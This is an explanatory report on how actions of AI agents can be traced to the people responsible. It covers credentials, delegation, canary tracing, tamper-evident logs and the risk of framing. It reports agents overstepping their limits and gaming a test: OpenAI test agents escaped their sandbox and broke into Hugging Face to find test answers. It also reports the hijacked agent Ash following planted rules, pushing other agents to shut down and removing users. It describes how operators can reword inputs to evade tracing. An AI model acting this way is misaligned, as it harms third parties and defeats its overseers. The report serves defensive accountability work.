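On 31 January the security company Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained 1.5 million keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. With these keys, an outsider could have posted as any agent. Wiz also changed a live post to confirm that it could edit other people's posts. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault independently,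 and that the news site 404 Media verified that the keys were accessible. Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz first made contact.

Nobody has confirmed that an outsider used a stolen key to post as somebody else's agent. That is only mildly reassuring, because Moltbook would have recorded such a post as the agent's own. An embarrassing post from before 1 February is therefore very weak evidence against the agent's owner. Later posts may be doubtful too, because a copied key works until the site replaces it, and Wiz's timeline lists repairs to the database but no replacement of the keys.

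A more basic problem was that people could pose as agents, and Reuters could not confirm that bots had written the site's posts, according to Claims Journal (2026). The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people.

Meta bought Moltbook, a network for AI agents, in March. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which a Meta executive praised it as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Tying agents to their owners makes good key management more important, because a thief who posts with a stolen key then implicates a named person.

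### Signed web requests

An agent can sign its requests without ever sending its secret. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft standard for this. The agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature. The draft forbids using shared secrets to sign these requests.

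A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a given address signed certain parts of a message. Meunier and Major say it does not prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

At a minimum, the agent signs the name of the website, its own key address and the signature's start and end times, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours apart. A signature that covers only these parts is valid for any page, action or content on that website until it expires. Anyone who sees the request can attach its signature to a different one, so the website's logs would be poor evidence of what the agent asked for. Agents can also sign the action, the page and a hash of the content. A buyer should insist on all three wherever a request could lead to an accusation.

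The draft also warns that careless software can allow framing. If a website stores public keys without recording which address each one came from, an attacker with a valid key of their own can claim a victim's address, and the website will attribute the request to the victim. The victim can't detect this or stop it by changing keys, because the website never consults the victim's address. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the address and the key as a pair. An auditor can test for this error before launch.

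### Delegation tokens and chains of agents

A signed request does not identify the principal or show what the principal allowed. The easiest way to supply both is to give the agent the password of its principal, Anna, but then the records attribute everything the agent does to her. NIST warns that running agents on people's accounts undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot later deny it. If Anna is innocent, she also has no evidence that the agent acted instead of her.

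A delegation token identifies Anna and the agent separately. In one method proposed by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, the agent presents its own credential and Anna's token to an authorisation server. The server then issues a new token that names Anna and the agent in separate fields and limits what the agent may do. Anyone who copies a plain token can use it, whereas a sender-constrained token works only if the sender also proves it has the agent's private key.

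This works well for one step, but agents increasingly hire other agents. Suppose Anna's assistant uses a booking agent, which uses a payment agent. If *S*₀ is the set of acts that Anna permits, and *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the permissions that the three agents receive in turn, the rule is

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ *S*₃.

Each agent may pass on no more permission than it received. If Anna allows $500 for a flight and the booking agent tells the payment agent that it may spend $5,000, the bank should refuse. Otsuka and colleagues explain that it often could not, because no widely deployed token carries a verifiable record of the whole delegation chain, and services have no common vocabulary for comparing sets of permissions.

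A dishonest agent in the middle can therefore falsely attribute a request to Anna or the agent before it, much as in the *AUDITA* attack. Adding more signatures to the request does not solve this. Meunier and Major allow one agent to sign over another's signature, but this shows only that the earlier signature was there, not that its owner consented to what came next.

To fix this, each party signs a grant that specifies the next agent's key and limits, and the last service checks every grant. AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, would link agents to their owners in a traceable chain. In April 2026, its security considerations section was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

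### A separate credential for each copy

Anyone with access to an agent's files can copy the agent, including its signing keys. If Anna's former partner kept a copy of her agent on an old laptop, both copies can sign as Anna's agent, and nobody can tell from the signature which one acted.

Hardware can separate them:

1. The agent starts in a protected part of a processor and creates its own private key there.
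2. The processor signs a statement containing a hash of the software it has loaded and the agent's new public key.
3. An issuer checks the processor's signature, compares the hash with a list of approved software, and issues a certificate that expires soon.
4. The agent signs its requests with the private key, which the hardware is designed never to release.

A copy of the agent on another machine has to create a different key and apply for its own certificate. Some companies already use a version of this without the special hardware. SPIRE, which issues credentials to other programs, first checks details such as the requesting program's software image and cloud account. These checks stop another program on the same machine from getting the agent's credential just by requesting it.

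*Who is the 'I' in AI* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that combines a cryptographic key with a hash of the model, a profile of the agent's behaviour and a link to a responsible person. The scheme is meant to catch an operator who registers one model and secretly runs another. It leaves out trusted hardware so that it will work on more machines. Otsuka and colleagues argue that behaviour cannot identify an agent, because the same prompt can lead the same agent to do different things. A change in behaviour over thousands of actions may well reveal a swapped model, but behaviour would be a poor basis for blaming a particular agent for a single act. The hash cannot distinguish copies of a model either, since they all have the same one.

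### The hijacked agent

A hijacked agent has valid credentials but carries out someone else's instructions. An attacker can hijack an agent without its key by putting text where the agent will read it and act on it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared document.

In a separate test, a researcher also hijacked Ash by persuading it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules, which Ash followed. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It also sent the document to another agent without being asked.

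All this came from Ash's own account and machine. Even the best hardware-backed credential would have verified every action, and the trail would have led to Chris, who had asked for none of it. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that current methods authenticate the container an agent runs in or the token it holds, but not the intent behind its next action.

Stronger credentials can make a false accusation more convincing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies each receive a harmful request in the name of a different principal. Principals ordered 30 of the requests, impostors sent 60, and hijacked agents sent 10. With weak credentials, 70 of the 100 named principals are innocent, so a sensible investigator will hesitate to blame any of them. Strong credentials are still worth having because they stop the 60 impostors, which prevents most of the harm in this example. But 10 of the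 remaining 40 requests come from hijacked agents, so blaming the named principal would be wrong in one case out of four, and those innocent principals could no longer plausibly say that anyone could have used their name.

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacker can do. For serious acts, the principal can also approve the exact transaction by signing its details, including the amount and the recipient. Approval requests should be rare. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get constant requests click "allow" without reading them. A record of such a click might count against the principal as proof of an intention they never had.

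Recording where each instruction came from also helps. The Model Context Protocol, which is widely used to connect agents to tools, does not link a tool's use to the approval behind it, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Without that link, a principal may be unable to show that an instruction came from a stranger's document.

### What the standards leave open

Governments and developers increasingly support traceable identity, the principle that an outsider should be able to trace an act to a particular agent, the principal behind it and the permission that principal gave. The agent's credentials should be limited in scope and time, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. These requirements are a sensible minimum, but a hijacked agent can meet all of them.

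Signed requests are probably the method closest to common use, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs the requests it sends to websites. The IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier and Major, became an official working group document on 1 September 2026. It does not cover delegation or authorisation, and it provides no way to revoke a key.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) to ask the public how to issue and revoke agents' keys, handle delegation and tie an agent's acts to a person's approval. It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The proposed project will begin with agents inside companies and will not at first cover outside agents from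 untrusted sources. Those are the agents that a shop or website is most likely to accuse and whose owners it knows least about.

Companies gave NIST much the same answer to a separate request for information. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that firms including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare want unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. They see NIST's existing identity guidelines as a foundation, but an incomplete one for agents.

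Payment protocols are designed to record what the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. A customer who is present signs the actual basket and price, so a hijacked agent can change little. A customer who will be away signs a more general instruction in advance. If an attacker steers the agent towards a bad purchase within the limits of that instruction, the mandate will make it look as though the customer approved it. The FIDO Alliance is also looking at ways to tie agents' credentials to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

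### Accountability and privacy

Anna may want her agent to read about an illness, compare divorce lawyers or look for another job. If the agent signs every request with the same key, the websites can combine their records and learn about all three. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol reduces anonymity. They advise against tying a key to one person and suggest using a key for a company or role instead. This protects Anna if thousands of customers share the company's key. But a website with a complaint must then rely on the company to identify the customer responsible, and the company could name the wrong one by mistake or on purpose.

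Many website operators do not need to identify anyone. They mainly want to keep out unwanted bots and stop the rest from overloading their sites. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that does this without tying a request to a particular sender, much as TrollThrottle limits comments without identifying the commenter.

The argument for requiring every agent to have an identity is good when agents can spend money, publish accusations or delete files, because victims need someone to hold responsible. It is much weaker when agents only read public pages. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. Such a registry could help someone investigating a complaint, but extending it to the person or organization each agent acts for would create a record of people's private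 errands that would attract thieves.

It would be better to match identification to what the agent is doing. An agent that only reads could stay anonymous while proving that it is within a rate limit. An agent that makes purchases could use a different pseudonym at each shop, and an issuer would reveal the principal only under a published procedure. That issuer must then be listed as a possible framer. Websites should also not treat an unsigned request as suspicious in itself. Meunier and Major note that a website can't tell anything about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is a bot.

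### Rules for issuing and withdrawing credentials

Each running copy of an agent should create its own private key, so that neither the issuer nor another copy has it. The issuer should confirm the principal's identity with something stronger than a name and record who requested the credential. The credential should identify the agent and the principal separately and list what the agent may do. An agent should not use its principal's password.

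A credential should expire when the agent's task ends, which may be within minutes for an agent created for one errand. An agent that runs for months should renew its credential often, and the issuer should repeat its checks whenever someone changes the model or the software. If the principal's permission has lapsed, the agent should have to ask for it again.

Revocation needs a deadline as well as a procedure. Under the signed-request draft, an operator can only remove a stolen key from its published list and wait for websites to refresh their copies. Forged requests may pass until the last copy expires. Suppose a thief copies a key at noon on Monday, the operator removes it at noon on Wednesday, and websites keep copies for a day, as in the draft's own example. Everything signed with that key from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday is in doubt, including the agent's genuine requests. For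 payments and other serious acts, the service should check with the issuer each time instead of relying on a stored copy. The revocation notice should state the period in doubt and make clear that the holder is not under suspicion. Such a notice would have helped the Nikon owners whose photographs lost their credentials.

Principals need a way to report a stolen credential without using it. The issuer should verify the reporter's identity, because otherwise a stranger could disable Anna's agent with a false report. It should then immediately suspend the credential, notify the services that rely on it, and give her a dated receipt. A dishonest principal may invent a theft to escape blame, so a report should pause any penalty without settling the case. A report made before the accusation deserves more weight than one made after. But many victims will learn of the theft only from the accusation,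 so nobody should treat a late report as a sign of guilt.

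## Tracing an agent's action to the party responsible

An agent that breaks into a computer system will not show a credential first, so its victim can see what it does but not who runs it. Most capable agents rely on a language model on a provider's servers, so the provider knows which account is using the model. But it doesn't see what the agent does with the model's answers, so neither the victim nor the provider can connect the break-in to the account.

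### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and reconstructed their actions from more than 17,000 recorded events, but still did not know which model they were using. The model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open one on the attacker's own machines.

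The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment without direct internet access. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day, after contacting Hugging Face about credentials it had found. Hugging Face therefore learned who was responsible a week after the intrusion ended, and only because OpenAI had investigated its own systems and come forward.

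The agents had also used access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. An investigator who relied on account names could have wrongly suspected those users. The agents were trying to pass a test and did not intend to blame anyone, so this was not a framing attack.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it had to switch to an open model on its own machines. Other victims may face the same problem.

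### How canary-based tracing works

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way for victims and providers to combine what they know. It uses a canary, which is distinctive content placed where an agent will read it, so that the provider can later find it in its logs. Besides the victim, the agent and the provider, the scheme involves an operator, who runs the agent and holds the account, and an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. It works as follows:

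1. The victim reports the agent to the authority. The authority places a canary, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read. This may be a reply to the agent's message or a file on a server it is searching.
2. The authority records when the agent read the canary. It sends the canary to each participating provider, with a narrow time window around that moment.
3. Each provider searches the text that agents sent to its models during the window.
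4. A provider that finds the canary has a list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend the operator, or pass the results to the authority for investigation.

The authority does not see unrelated sessions, and the provider keeps the request secret from the operator. Honest operators do not have to register their agents or identify themselves to every website.

Any passage the agent has read can serve as a canary if it is long enough to be unique within the window. In principle, Hugging Face could have sent providers distinctive text that its servers had returned to the intruders. But OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests for it as well as its customers' sessions. The method also cannot trace an agent that runs an open model on its operator's own hardware, because no provider has a log of it.

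### How accurate the tracing is

Reference codes work very well when operators are not trying to hide. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, the search found every code that reached the model, but some codes were lost on the way, for example when a program summarised a web page before the agent's model read it. A chance match with a long random code is practically impossible.

An operator who wants to avoid tracing can have software reword everything the agent reads, which destroys the code. For such operators, the researchers use traits that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Each trait is common, so the authority plants a secret combination. In the test on conversations, it picked from a list of 30 writing habits. There are 142,506 ways to pick five of them. If *K* is the secret set and *P* is the set of traits the provider detects in a session, the session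 matches when

|*P* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*,

where *m* is the required number of matching traits. A higher *m* produces fewer false matches but misses more of the right sessions.

| Type of session | Traits required | Right session found | After general rewording | After rewriting aimed at the listed traits | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
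| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting to evade the search can also remove details that an agent may need for its work. In a test with nine planted traits, it removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the conversations. An operator could instead discard every input that might match, but at the strict setting the researchers tested, this would remove 84% of ordinary conversations.

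The last column of the table matters most to innocent account holders. If 10,000 other conversations are active during the window, a false match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong accounts. Planting nine traits and requiring six to match lowers the rate to 0.2%, but that still produces 20 wrong accounts, and the search then finds the right session only 79% of the time. A large provider may have far more than 10,000 sessions open. A match on traits is therefore a reason to look at an account, but it is much weaker evidence than a match on a random code.

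Some of these figures are also uncertain. The false match rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the traits easier to detect.

### Wrong attributions

Chocron and colleagues describe the results as candidates for review, like alerts from intrusion-detection software. They recommend that providers accept requests only from authorised parties, log those requests, and review each result before acting on it. The number of traits required should depend on how much a false match would harm the account holder. Placing a canary where the agent never goes is harmless, because the search will then find nothing.

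A correct match can still mislead. The provider sees what went into its model but not what the agent did outside it, so a match shows only that a session under a certain account received the canary. The authority needs its own evidence to link that session to the harm. The agent may also have been hijacked.

The design assumes that the provider searches honestly and reports what it finds, and explicitly excludes providers that are compromised or working with an attacker. It also assumes that authorised requesters have a legitimate reason to ask. The researchers tested whether operators could escape tracing, but not whether anyone could use the system to frame an innocent account holder. Until someone tests this, neither the provider nor the requester can be ruled out as a source of framing attacks.

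### A record that several agents share

Canaries are for agents run by strangers. Inside a company, the agents are usually known, but several may have contributed to the harm, and their suppliers will want to blame one another. Ordinary logs do not settle such disputes, because they do not prove who wrote each entry or that none are missing.

*AUDITA*, by two researchers at Duke University, proposes a record for this purpose. Each agent signs every message it sends to another agent. The message includes its content, its author, the hashes of the earlier messages it responds to, and its intended effect. An agent that cites an earlier message admits that it acted because of that message.

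A recorder collects the messages. At the end of each fixed period, it computes a single hash that depends on all the period's messages, links it to the previous period's hash, and signs the result. The suppliers, the owner, the insurer and the regulator can all keep copies of this short code. If somebody later changes, inserts or removes a message, the record will no longer match their copies. Such a record is called a tamper-evident log because it exposes tampering, though it cannot prevent it.

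In tests with an ordinary unsigned log, forged entries framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. In the signed record, forged entries failed verification and changed nothing. When messages were deleted, Audita could give only a range for each agent's responsibility instead of a single number. In 450 deletion tests, the range always contained the true value, and Audita flagged every deletion and identified the author of the missing message.

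### Calculating responsibility

An investigation starts by defining the harm as a condition that is either true or false, such as "the company paid a fake invoice". Audita follows the citations back from that event and discards any message whose intended effect never happened. It then looks for causes among the remaining messages.

A cause is a set of messages *X* that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, with nothing in the set that could be left out. Sometimes this works only if certain other events, *W*, stay as they actually were. Each agent with a message in *X* gets the grade

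responsibility = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where |*X*| and |*W*| are the numbers of items in the two sets. If an agent contributed to several causes, its highest grade counts.

Suppose two agents, A and B, check invoices for a company, and the company pays a fake one. The grades depend on how the approvals worked:

| How approval works | What would have prevented the payment | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve, and both do | Either agent refusing: one item in *X*, none in *W* | A: 1, B: 1 |
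| Either can approve, and both do | Both agents refusing: two items in *X*, none in *W* | A: ½, B: ½ |
| A approves; B, the backup, would have approved if A had not | A refusing while B stays silent: one item in *X*, one in *W* | A: ½, B: 0 |

The grades are not shares of the blame, and they need not add up to 1. An agent that fails to act can also receive a grade. If a supervising agent should have stopped the payment but sent no message, Audita treats the missing message as an event that could have been different.

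Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the events with that cause changed. It reports the cause only if the harm becomes less likely.

### Involvement and culpability

A high grade means that an agent was causally involved, not that it did anything wrong. If an attacker gives a harmful command, cites another agent's proper message as the reason, and would have behaved well without that message, then the message was a cause of the harm. Every signature is genuine, and a rerun without the message averts the harm. No record can prevent this kind of framing, because everything recorded is true.

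Under Audita, an agent is therefore culpable only if it was involved and broke one of its duties, which are rules that its operator registers in advance. A program must be able to check each duty using only the messages the agent signed, the messages it received, and any required message it failed to send. Neither another agent's accusation nor a bad outcome counts as evidence of a breach.

*AUDITA* proves that under these rules, no coalition of agents can make a rule-following agent culpable, even if all its members hold valid keys. In tests of 600 incidents, attackers raised the victim's involvement to the maximum every time, but Audita never found the victim culpable. Each time, it also produced a certificate identifying the attacker. The certificate shows that the victim's involvement disappears when the attacker's conduct is replaced with the behaviour its operator had declared.

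The victim here really was a cause, and the certificate shows that somebody arranged for this. Non-frameability is different because it concerns false evidence.

The proof depends mostly on how culpability is defined, so the protection is only as good as the list of duties. When the researchers kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A supplier that writes the duties for everyone's agents strongly influences who will be blamed, so all the parties should agree on those duties before anything goes wrong.

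The paper also proves that no set of such duties can both clear every agent that follows the rules and catch every harmful mistake. An agent may fulfill all its duties and still make an honest error. Some investigations will therefore end with nobody found culpable, which protects innocent agents but may not satisfy the victim.

### What Audita assumes

The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

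- **Investigators can replay the system exactly.** This requires fixed versions of the models, the same random settings, and running the replays one at a time. With models on a provider's servers, replays usually give only statistical evidence.
- **Agents influence one another only through the record.** When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, some of the responsibility became invisible. Across 1,200 tests, Audita never blamed anyone too much as a result, but it could not see everyone who had contributed.
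- **Nobody steals a signing key.** Audita treats whatever an agent's key has signed as that agent's own conduct.

These assumptions don't fit hijacked agents well, because the hijacker's instruction comes from outside the record but the agent signs the harmful message itself. A finding that an agent broke its rules should therefore not automatically count against its principal.

Each additional candidate cause also doubles the computation, and exact answers take more than a second when there are more than about eight candidates. The evidence so far comes from simulated incidents and from language models solving school mathematics problems, not from working factories or payment systems.

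### Judges that name one culprit

A simpler approach is to give a language model the log and ask which agent caused the failure. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on 184 records of failed tasks. The best methods in the original study identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step that caused the failure 14.2% of the time.

Newer results are better on steps but not clearly better on agents. In *AUDITA*, a 72-billion-parameter model identified the right agent in 41% to 51% of cases and the right step in 26% to 34%, depending on how the researchers put the question. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models on 121 of the cases. A single judge picked the right agent 31% to 41% of the time, while picking at random would be right about 36% of the time because most of these cases involve only two or three agents. When the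 agents that had done the task reviewed it and voted, accuracy rose to between 50% and 58%. None of these tests used the strongest current models, which may do better.

Judges also tend to blame an agent that merely looks odd. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues planted faults in a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, and gave one of them, the Fundamentals Analyst, data with a harmless but conspicuous error in its dates. In 85 runs per model where the fault lay elsewhere, a single judge blamed this analyst 36 to 68 times. The agents also voted on who was at fault. With two of the models, they found the culprit in about 85% and 83% of runs when they voted independently after reviewing their own work. Accuracy fell to about 36% and 34% when they read one another's reports first, because many of them joined in blaming the wrong analyst. This is a reason to collect answers from several judges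 before letting them confer.

A judge may also name somebody when nobody is at fault. *AUDITA* tests this on 300 accidents that had no culprit. The language models named a culprit in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer, whereas Audita never named one.

This test favours Audita somewhat, because the researchers built the accidents around the same theory of causation that Audita uses. In the mathematics tests, which involved real model errors, Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a single judge and 0.223 for the best competing method. But on a smaller model, that method did better than Audita. On the Who&When records, which investigators cannot replay, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, no better than an ordinary judge, so most of Audita's advantage comes from being able to rerun events.

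### Blaming the link between two agents

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which of two agents is at fault. Suppose agent A passes a task to agent B, and B rejects it, claiming the signature is invalid. Either A sent an invalid signature or B is lying about a valid one, and nobody else saw the exchange.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) proposes blaming the link between A and B in such cases. Its system is for agents with different owners that pass a task along a chain. Each agent signs its message and includes a hash of the previous one, so the record travels with the task and needs no central recorder. An auditor checks the record afterwards.

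Some violations identify one agent. For example, if an agent signs two different messages for the same step, the signatures prove that it cheated. When a message from agent A to agent B fails its check, the auditor names both because at least one of them misbehaved. If both were honest, A would have signed correctly, the message would have arrived intact and B would have accepted it. If a task disappears, the auditor finds the longest valid record and names the last sender and the intended receiver.

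This conclusion holds only if messages between honest agents always arrive intact and on time. Otherwise, a network fault could implicate two honest agents. Even when messages are reliable, one of the two blamed agents may be innocent, and punishing both would punish it too. Laws and colleagues suggest counting how often each agent appears in a blamed link over time. A dishonest agent will appear in many, while its honest partners will have clean records with everyone else. This requires agents to work with a variety of partners.

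Cryptography cannot catch an agent that follows the protocol but gives a false answer. For these cases, the auditor asks a language model to pick one culprit from the record. Across 13 kinds of attack, the auditor blamed the attacker 98% of the time. Average precision was lower, at 83%, mainly because in four kinds of attack the auditor also named an innocent neighbour, which counts as 50% precision. The hardest attack to attribute was a corrupted intermediate result, for which the auditor blamed an innocent agent in 17% of cases.

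On seven kinds of attack, GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent model, identified the attacker 64% of the time with a prompt adapted from Who&When and 96% of the time with one written for cases involving malicious agents.

These results apply only when an attack has happened. The auditor is told to assume that an attack occurred and that at most one agent was responsible, so the tests do not measure how often it would accuse someone after an ordinary failure. The system also assumes that dishonest agents do not work together, whereas Audita's main guarantee covers coalitions. An owner should first establish that somebody interfered with the task. When reading the auditor's findings, the owner should distinguish a contradiction between two signatures, which is proof that others can check, from a language model's choice of culprit, which is an opinion.

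### What to arrange before an incident

Most of this evidence has to exist before an incident occurs. A company whose systems outside agents may visit should keep the exact text those systems send, with accurate times, so that providers can search for it. Providers need a contact point for search requests, a way to verify who is asking, and logs that cover their own experiments as well as their customers' accounts.

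A company that runs several agents together should have them sign and cite their messages from the start, and give copies of the sealed hashes to someone outside the company. It should also keep the model versions it used, since investigators cannot rerun an incident with a model that no longer exists. If a provider controls the model and may withdraw it, the company should ask how long that version will stay available.

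## Deciding what a match justifies

Good records help an investigator work out what happened, but somebody still has to decide what to do about the person the system identified. That decision depends on how likely the person is to be guilty, which can't be determined from a false match rate alone.

### How likely a flagged account is to be guilty

All the numbers in this example are invented. A service has 1,000,000 accounts, and the owners of 100 of them have done what its system looks for. The system flags 95 of those 100. It also flags one innocent account by accident and 18 more because somebody framed their owners. If *G* is the number of guilty accounts flagged, *A* the number flagged by accident and *F* the number framed, the probability that a flagged account is guilty is

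*G* / (*G* + *A* + *F*) = 95 / (95 + 1 + 18) = 95/114,

or about 83%. One flagged owner in six is innocent. The supplier could still truthfully tell a court that the system falsely matches only one innocent account in a million, and a juror might take this to mean that the accused has a one in a million chance of being innocent.

Suppose the supplier makes accidental errors a thousand times rarer. The probability rises only to 84%, because the 18 framed accounts are still there.

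A second check helps much more. Suppose it passes 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones. On average, 85.5 guilty accounts and 1.9 innocent ones remain, so the probability of guilt is about 98%. Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the second check, the odds of guilt are 95 to 19, or 5 to 1. The check is nine times as likely to pass a true match as a false one, so the odds become 45 to 1.

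This works only if one attacker cannot defeat both checks. If whoever framed the 18 accounts can also make the second check implicate them, all 18 remain, and the probability falls back to 83%. The service is then worse off than before, because the second check has cleared nine or ten guilty accounts.

| Situation | Guilty accounts left | Innocent accounts left | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
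| One check | 95 | 19 | 83% |
| One check, with accidental errors a thousand times rarer | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| A second check that the framers cannot defeat | 85.5 | 1.9 | 98% |
| A second check that the framers also defeat | 85.5 | 18.1 | 83% |

The number of framed accounts matters most, and an operator is least likely to know it because successful framing goes uncounted. The first row would be 99% with no framing and about 50% with 95 framed accounts. An operator should therefore try several values and be wary of any policy that is fair only if framing is rare.

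The result is also an average across account holders. A match is weaker evidence against someone who is more likely than most to be framed, such as a person in a bitter divorce or an election campaign.

### Arrests after accidental matches

US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Face recognition software had wrongly identified her as a bank thief in a case from Fargo, North Dakota. TechSpot and The Korea Daily's *AI facial recognition* (2026) report that she spent six months in jail. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, reports four months in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) and adds that independent records cleared her. Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition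 False Arrest* (2026).

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued the detective, and on 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found that the detective does not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits. The ruling does not establish Osorio's allegation that the detective relied on the match alone.

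Another man is suing several Florida law enforcement agencies over an arrest he blames on face recognition, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts his arrest among more than a dozen in recent years linked to the technology. The true number may be higher, because an arrested person does not always learn that police got the name from software.

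These cases show what can follow a false match, whatever its cause, though nobody has suggested that anyone framed the people involved. A framed person would probably find it harder to clear their name. The software picked Osorio by chance, so he was probably somewhere else at the time and able to prove it. A framer can choose an evening when Anna is at home alone and nobody can confirm where she was.

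According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy that treated face recognition only as a source of leads. If that is right, the written policy did not prevent the arrest. A stricter version would require officers seeking a warrant to tell the judge that software supplied the name, and to list the evidence that does not depend on the match.

### Preserving the evidence and asking who could have made it

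The US National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published a short guide for judges who suspect that AI fabricated a piece of evidence. According to committee papers from U.S. Courts (2026), the guide advises them to ask where the evidence came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it, and whether anything corroborates it. The same questions suit almost any automated accusation.

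An operator that has kept only the result of a search can't answer questions about the match well. It should save the original file, as far as the law allows, along with the search settings, the software version, the threshold, and every candidate the system returned, including lower-ranked ones. In *Mendones*, the plaintiffs submitted deepfakes, which are realistic recordings made with AI. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but the plaintiffs' account required features that only an iPhone 15 or later has. A screenshot of the video would not have preserved that metadata. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* warns that future fakes will not be so obvious.

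The investigator should then list everyone who could have produced the evidence, starting with the possible framers in the system's specification and including the accuser and the investigator's own colleagues. In one federal case in Texas, an innocent person was indicted because an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence. The government later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the details came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that nobody has established that the informant used AI.

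Police in Derbyshire, England, are investigating one of their own officers for allegedly using AI to create evidence in several cases. They had made no arrest by mid-June 2026, according to *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026). The allegation does not show that the officer framed anyone, but it is a good reason to record who handled a file inside a police force as carefully as who supplied it.

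### Corroboration that does not share the same weakness

Two pieces of evidence can agree because they are both right or because the same thing misled them both. Suppose software matches Anna to the person in a shop's video, and a detective shows her photograph to the shop assistant, who recognises her. The assistant's recognition adds very little, because the software chose Anna for her resemblance to the person in the video and the assistant may be noticing the same resemblance.

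A second face recognition program has much the same problem, since a good photograph of Anna may fool both. A second copy of a network log has it too, as does a second watermark detector that uses the same key. In the example with a million accounts, adding such a check would leave the probability of guilt near 83%, even though the case file would look stronger.

A useful test is whether someone who faked the first signal would have needed different access to fake the second. Someone who can hold Anna's photograph up to a camera usually cannot pay with her bank card in the same shop. Her phone's location is also independent of the photograph, unless the suspected framer is a former partner who still has her password. The investigator therefore has to decide who might have framed her before deciding what counts as corroboration.

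Evidence that fails to clear Anna is not corroboration either. If she has no alibi, the same would be true of an innocent person who was at home alone. The investigator should look for evidence that is likely if she is guilty and unlikely if she isn't, such as stolen goods in her possession.

The search should also include evidence that might clear her, even if the match looks perfect, as it did with Olympic Destroyer's forged header.

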